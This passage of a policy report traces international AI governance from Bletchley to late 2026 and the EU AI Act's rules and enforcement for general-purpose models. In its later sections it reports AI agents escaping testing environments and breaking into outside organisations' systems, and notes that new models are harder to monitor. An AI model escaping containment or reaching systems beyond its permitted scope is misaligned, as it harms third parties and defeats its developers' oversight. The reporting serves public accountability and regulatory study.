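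### Bletchley and the Seoul promises

Two days after the G7 published its code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, signed a declaration there. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and Natorski notes that they singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also said frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test their systems.

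The more practical agreement came on the second day, when ten governments, the EU and the leading Western developers held a smaller meeting without China. They agreed that governments should help test new models before release, which led to national testing institutes and a network among them. Even at the high point of agreement, the United States and China had signed the same warning but had not agreed to test anything together.

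At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Besides Silicon Valley companies, they included Zhipu in China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Mistral in France. Each framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

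This text comes closer to a norm on release than any other from these years. Its weakness is that each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Its list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Mistral or Zhipu. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August.

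It is harder to establish whether companies followed their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that reply is some evidence that a norm existed, but the parliamentarians could do nothing further. No signatory has announced that it abandoned a model because a risk exceeded the company's limit, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is because no model exceeded a limit or because the limits are lenient.

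### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the data protection treaty of 1981, tried to make AI rules binding. Its ministers adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, negotiators from the organisation's 46 members, the EU and eleven non-member states worked on it for two years.

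Those eleven were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five are Latin American, and none is African or belongs to ASEAN. States that took part in the talks may sign the convention, but a state that did not, such as Kenya, must wait until it is in force and then needs an invitation and the consent of every existing party.

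The convention requires states to adopt laws or other measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. They must also protect their elections and public debate, let people challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention does not cover defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

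Negotiators argued hardest over how the convention should cover companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. For all other private activity, a government may either apply the same obligations or address the risks by other suitable means, and it must declare its choice. American negotiators had pressed for this flexibility. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, especially welcomed governments' freedom to fit the measures to their own legal systems. But this freedom also lets a government join without placing any new legal duty on a frontier developer.

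The convention is weaker still on testing before release. It generally does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It would therefore not normally cover a laboratory's decision to skip a test for bioweapons risk.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. Canada, Israel, Japan and the EU have also signed, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. Signing does not bind a state, and the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The European Parliament backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, leaving the final decision to the EU's governments, as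 Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains. North Macedonia still had to compare the convention with its own law before it could ratify.

### The refusals in Paris

France and India hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and shifted its focus away from catastrophic risk. Sixty countries, including China, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI and a narrower digital divide, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

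The United States and Britain had almost opposite reasons for not signing the declaration, to judge from the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that governments should put growth ahead of safety. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

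Some doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the security argument it had given.

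The United Kingdom, which had started the AI summits, no longer endorsed the same text as most participants. The United States, which had the most frontier developers, had publicly turned against restraining those developers.

### Access and sovereignty: BRICS, New Delhi and Shanghai

Many developing countries complained instead that a few rich states and companies controlled the technology. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, made this its theme in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In their statement, the BRICS leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and affirm each country's right to write its own rules. They want easier access to AI and to "critical components", which in practice would include chips. They also favour open-source development and warn against technical standards that keep smaller companies and poorer countries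 out of the market.

The statement treats safety mostly as a general aim. The leaders call for independent audits to find bias and for systems designed to make fraud and cyberattacks easier to detect. They recommend prudence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and worry mainly that a few actors might control it. The statement does not require developers to test models before releasing them.

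India took up the same concerns when it hosted the next global summit in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration probably attracted those four countries because it required so little. Its signatories "take note" of a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources and of other optional projects. On safety, they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and the Trusted AI Commons, an optional shared library of testing tools and benchmarks. Several developers separately promised at the summit to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages.

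China wanted a permanent institution, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

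The agreement's stated goal is beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists more specific functions: common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI. The standards could eventually cover how developers test frontier models. None of these functions gives WAICO a role in deciding whether a company may release a frontier model.

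*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion held that July by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and its partners. Speakers called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of commitments, and said it had few African participants. The second point does not match the membership, since ten of the twenty-nine founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also founders. WAICO offers African governments a chance to take part from the start, which the Council of Europe did not.

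India did not join, although it had much in common with the founders. It hosted the BRICS summit in September 2026 and produced a New Delhi Declaration whose AI passages are close to India's own February text. The leaders promised to carry out their 2025 statement and called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint (2026). They also congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged China's Shanghai conference, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026).

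### Pax Silica

The American grouping began with Pax Silica, a State Department project to secure AI's supply chain of minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Seven countries signed its first declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists frontier models as one layer of the supply chain. The signatories will try to give trusted partners access to every layer and will cooperate to keep sensitive technology away from everyone else.

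Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the project, told a congressional committee that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", New India Abroad reports. BRICS leaders worry about the same dependence, but they proposed access for every country, while Helberg proposed a circle of trusted suppliers.

Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined in February 2026 at its own AI summit (Open, *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The EU followed on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), as did Argentina, Chile, Germany, Kazakhstan and others. Tanner and colleagues put the total after that summit at 24. Three weeks later in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in founding WAICO.

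Thirty-five governments signed a second text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). They support "pro-growth" regulation that helps companies to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI. They want regulators to make testing easier for companies, but do not ask developers to do any. Helberg said that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He had also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. He thought the compact's stress on digital sovereignty would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments, according to Brussels Report (2026).

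The EU's signature is awkward because its own AI Act restricts what developers may do. The statement is not binding and does not change the Act, but American officials can quote its description of good regulation to the European governments that signed it.

Washington had held up the release of an Anthropic model, and participants in the Brookings discussion said many partners joined Pax Silica for reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Several of the same participants doubted that Pax Silica could offer much, because it had published no roadmap. The State Department planned three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, the first for a system to speed AI-related cargo through Panama's ports.

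On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, the United States and nine partners, went further on security by signing the San Francisco Declaration (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", defined broadly enough to include software and knowledge whose theft or misuse could endanger the signatories. The weights of a frontier model seem to qualify. The signatories also planned five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

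### The G7 and the UN in the summer of 2026

G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in any of their texts from the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, Tanner and colleagues found. They could have used the summit to strengthen the Hiroshima code, whose reporting framework officials had updated in May. France also invited the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders, the first such lunch at a G7 summit.

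The leaders were more specific about children, calling for AI systems suited to the user's age, safety built in at the design stage and joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. Seven governments with very different views on regulation could agree on this because the harm is visible and no government wants to defend it. Neither is true of catastrophic risks from frontier models. The rest of the talks on AI dealt mainly with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

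The UN offered the only forum open to every state. The Global Digital Compact had led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members come from every UN region. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's first report appeared in July 2026. It estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late. The chairs made no policy recommendations, which they thought would politicise the science. Leaving them out may protect the panel's standing with Washington and Beijing, but a small state looking for a testing standard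 will not find one in the report.

All 193 UN members could take part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

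### Testing and release against access and development

The rival groupings differ less over how developers should test frontier models than over who should have the models.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Testing and release | Access and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers of the most advanced systems | Internal and outside tests before and after release; public reports on new models | Encourages AI for global problems such as health and climate |
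| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The companies that signed | No release if a severe risk stays above the company's own limit | No promise of access for poorer countries |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | Mainly governments | Independent audits for bias, with no link to release | A right for every country to develop and use AI; open source |
| India declaration, 2026 | Governments and international bodies | Optional shared tools and benchmarks | Affordable access through voluntary projects |
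| WAICO's listed functions, 2026 | Member states | Common technical standards | Wider access; open source |
| Pax Silica statements, 2025 and 2026 | Partner governments | Rules that make it easier for companies to test and deploy | Access for trusted partners; protection from rivals |

Only the first two rows include demands on developers before they release a model, and both date from before the split. The later groupings mostly didn't address those demands, though they didn't reject them either. Six countries and ten companies returned to outside testing only in the Paris Call of November 2026.

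Governments and researchers disagree about whether the large number of groups is itself a problem. The BRICS leaders warned in 2025 that fragmentation would weaken the legitimacy of global rules, although several of their governments helped to found another organisation a year later. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central operator and keeps working when one part fails. They argue that several overlapping groups can try different approaches, and that like-minded allies can cooperate more deeply than the whole UN could.

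The G7's experience partly supports them, because the OECD's reporting framework continued despite the leaders' silence at Évian. But a network is resilient only if somebody in it keeps doing each job. WAICO, BRICS and Pax Silica could all succeed without anyone setting a minimum test for a frontier model. The deepest cooperation among allies also leaves out the states with the least influence, as in the G7, which has no African or Latin American member.

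Widening access to frontier AI can conflict with caution about releasing it. A government that already feels excluded may see staged release as another way of keeping it behind, and may prefer open weights, which it can adapt without anyone's permission, even though nobody can recall them. In the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China has gained from the preference for open weights. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought it had helped other countries more by publishing models than through any diplomatic promise, though they also saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons.

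Shared testing tools would serve both demands. At a UN technology summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, and India's Trusted AI Commons has a similar purpose. With such tools, a ministry in Nairobi could check how a model behaves in Swahili before buying it, but only after the developer had decided to release it.

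## The European Union's law for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The declarations and codes of these years left each developer to decide when its model was safe to release, while the EU wrote a law with fines for violations. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

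### How models entered a law about uses

The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans. A model that could screen applicants, write poems and debug software did not fit this scheme, because its developer did not know how customers would use it. A German firm that built a hiring tool on an American model would have carried nearly all the duties, although it could not see how the developer had trained the model or fix the model's flaws.

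National governments began discussing the gap in late 2021. Their common position of December 2022, adopted six days after ChatGPT's launch, would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing that developers of "foundation models" test them, reduce foreseeable risks, register them in an EU database and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

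Parliament and the governments had to agree on one text, and by October 2023 they seemed close to a deal that would place the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They were thinking partly of their own companies. Mistral had started in Paris that spring, with the former French digital minister Cédric O among its advisers, and Germany had high hopes for Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

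They argued that fixed duties weigh more on a newcomer than on Google, and that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. Parliament's negotiators replied that without duties on developers, thousands of small firms would each have to check what one developer could check once, with much better information. The negotiators also refused to rely on promises alone for the most powerful models.

The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have some duties, and developers of models with systemic risk would have more. A code of practice would supply the technical detail. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft less than three months after the deal, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard many arguments for protecting Europe's independence from American companies.

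The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that.

### What every developer must do

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Selling access over the internet counts as putting a model on the market. Before doing so, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact.

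Each developer must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model, so that a German firm building a hiring tool, for example, knows what the model can and cannot do.

The other two duties concern training data. A 2019 EU copyright law lets companies copy web pages for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, for instance through a machine-readable notice on the site. The Act requires AI developers to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Its preamble extends this duty to models trained outside Europe, so that developers gain no advantage by training in a country with looser rules. Lawyers dispute whether the EU can regulate copying done outside its territory, and the preamble is not legally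 binding by itself.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks for the main data collections and an explanation of other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). This is much less detailed than a list of works, so a novelist could learn that a developer used a certain collection of books, but would have to find out elsewhere whether it included her novel.

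Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 training operations. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, four more duties apply:

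- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, how low a risk must be or how soon "without undue delay" is. The Code of Practice was meant to provide those details.

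### Writing the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers, campaigners and officials could comment. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance. After three drafts, the experts missed the May 2025 deadline and published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. That same month, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years, but the Commission kept to its date for general-purpose models.

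The Code has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and a much longer one on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under this last chapter, a signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risk. It then examines every new model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

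For biological weapons, for example, the developer describes how someone might use the model to cause an epidemic, tests whether the model gives real help, and estimates the remaining risk with safeguards in place. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. It sends the AI Office a report on all this by the time of release, though in some cases it gets a short extension.

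Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already examined or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. The Act's article on these models mentions evaluation and adversarial testing but not outside evaluators, so a developer that rejects the Code has some grounds to argue that the Act does not require outside testing.

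The Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

The Code goes further than the Seoul promises because the AI Office receives the reasoning behind a release and can punish a company whose safety measures fall short of the Act. But companies still propose their own limits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 letter in which a group of campaigners and researchers told EU leaders that the hardest duties rely on developers' own statements, and that the EU should learn to check claims about computing power and test results.

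### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Google signed but warned that parts of the Code might slow releases in Europe or expose trade secrets. No Chinese company was among the first signatories in August 2025.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

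Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as Google, but without signing it lacks an agreed way to show that it has fulfilled them. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other companies should expect more questions. It can also count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

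### What the omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act after months of complaints from industry and the US government. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's powers over models began, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

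The main change delays the rules for high-risk uses, which the law originally focused on. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Companies with generative systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

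The delay did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and order changes. While the text was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out that the delay would not affect these powers. The rules for general-purpose models, which hardly existed in 2021 and which three large governments tried to remove in 2023, therefore apply first, and most of the original rules do not yet apply to employers and banks.

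An older concession, still in place, gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The concession matters less every month because few people will still be using a model from early 2025 by then.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It had held such talks with developers for a year before it could compel anything, but until August 2026 a company could decline. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and still had no access to it, while OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

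The AI Office can now demand documents and then access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors are doing. This is sensible, because a developer that knew the test questions could prepare the model for them. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it considers whether they have had contracts with that developer or any other developer in the previous twelve months.

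If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A company facing a fine first receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer. These procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

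The staff for this work is small. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In October the news agency AFP put the total at about 125. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

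### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, dates the requests to 29 August. That cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

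One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The summary is one of the Act's simplest requirements and had been mandatory for a year. These companies risk a fine if they ignore the questions or give misleading answers.

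The harder cases came from that summer's tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September Google reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model reached three companies (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before they told the public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

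*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

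Bloomberg places the questions about the incidents in October. Virkkunen gives a more precise account, in which a general request came first and specific questions followed on 6 November. Her account also fits the report in KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that each company received two requests and that the answers arrived on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and its position was the same on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had not fined any developer under the model rules.

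### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened in tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the issue as whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment, and several lawyers think it does not.

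Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who read the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg of another approach, which treats the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

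The text gives that second approach some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would mean little if the article covered nothing before release. Still, Article 55 applies to developers of models with systemic risk, and a company might argue that it had no duties for the model that escaped because that model was not yet on the market. The EU's courts would have to decide, which could take years.

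According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament say that current rules do not apply to research and testing and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission rejects their claim. Legislators rarely argue that their own law covers less than the regulator says, and companies' lawyers are likely to quote Benifei.

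The answer matters outside the EU. A model that escapes during testing can do damage anywhere, and a developer can hardly contain its tests in a way that protects only Europeans. If the Commission wins this argument, better containment in California would protect hospitals in Nigeria as much as those in France.

### The largest fine against the cost of leaving

The ceiling on fines is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

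OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $390 million, or 3 percent of that revenue. OpenAI does not publish how much of its revenue comes from the EU. If the share were 15 percent, leaving the EU market would cost it $1.95 billion a year, five times the maximum fine. Leaving would be cheaper only if the EU brought in less than 3 percent of its revenue and the company expected the maximum fine every year. Leaving would also not cancel a fine for past conduct, because the Commission has five years to impose one.

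The calculation is different for a company that earns most of its money from other products. Meta's turnover in 2025 was about $201 billion, which puts its maximum fine near $6 billion. It earned $38.4 billion from customers in Europe in 2024, although its "Europe" includes some countries outside the EU. Meta would never give up that revenue over an AI model, but it can withhold the model and keep Facebook and Instagram running. If a new model would earn Meta $500 million a year in the EU, the maximum fine would be about twelve times what Meta would lose each year by withholding it. Basing fines on total turnover therefore gives a diversified company a stronger reason to withhold a model that might not comply than it gives a company that sells little besides AI.

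A fine may also be too small to change a decision about timing. Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of revenue. A developer that feared losing its lead during two more months of testing might prefer to risk the fine. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is the greater threat, because using it would take away the revenue the developer was hurrying to earn.

### Which duties spread beyond Europe

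European rules matter to a government in Nairobi or Jakarta if they change the model its own citizens use. Christoph (2026) and Iradukunda (2025) each make one of the two arguments that Schwab and colleagues report. Christoph argues that developers can vary only the paperwork from one market to another, while Iradukunda argues that the safety measures are in the model itself. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where reducing risk may eventually mean changing the model, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether the Code already requires such changes.

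Some duties are easy to confine to Europe. A developer can send the AI Office a long risk report without sending it to Indonesia's ministry. Incident reports also go to the AI Office, which treats them as confidential. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October that the rules had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details. Other governments cannot learn from this information if they have no access to it. The summaries of training data are an exception, because anyone can read them once they are online.

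Other duties are hard to confine to the EU. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, so leaving out a French newspaper's articles leaves them out for Brazilian users as well. Security against theft protects the same weights wherever the customers are.

Safeguards fall between the two. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, which builds the refusal into the weights that every customer uses. It can also run a filter that checks each request and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter runs on the developer's servers, so the developer could set it differently for each country. Iradukunda's argument from cost is therefore stronger for trained refusals than for filters.

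A developer has little reason in practice to turn off a bioweapons filter outside the EU, because an attacker could cause an epidemic as easily in Brazil as in Belgium. But this also makes it harder to credit the EU for safeguards that apply worldwide. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons worldwide in May 2025, two months before the Code was finished, and the Code drew on frameworks that leading developers already had. To some extent the EU wrote down what the more careful companies were already doing and made it harder for them to stop. That is useful, but it is not what Bradford meant by the Brussels effect.

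There is little evidence that companies have changed their conduct because of the EU. xAI released its overdue safety framework a few weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. The timing suggests that the Code helped, although xAI was also under pressure over its Seoul promise. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission early notice of that summer's escapes, which is stronger evidence because American companies were reporting to a European regulator on tests carried out at home. Yet neither case shows a developer changing a model's training to satisfy the EU and then selling the changed model everywhere.

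Since January 2026, California's law has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a change made after that date could be due to either that law or the Code. Outside evaluation before release would be a better test, because the Code requires it and California only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The AI Office asked about this in August 2026. If it published even a summary of the answers, other governments could see whether the practice had spread.

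### Late and missing launches in Europe

Companies can also respond to strict rules by releasing a product later in Europe or not releasing it there at all. This has happened often enough that critics of EU regulation cite it as proof of the AI Act's drawbacks, but the best-known cases mostly involve other laws.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
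| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy questions from Ireland's regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes developers based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, mainly over privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited competition law |
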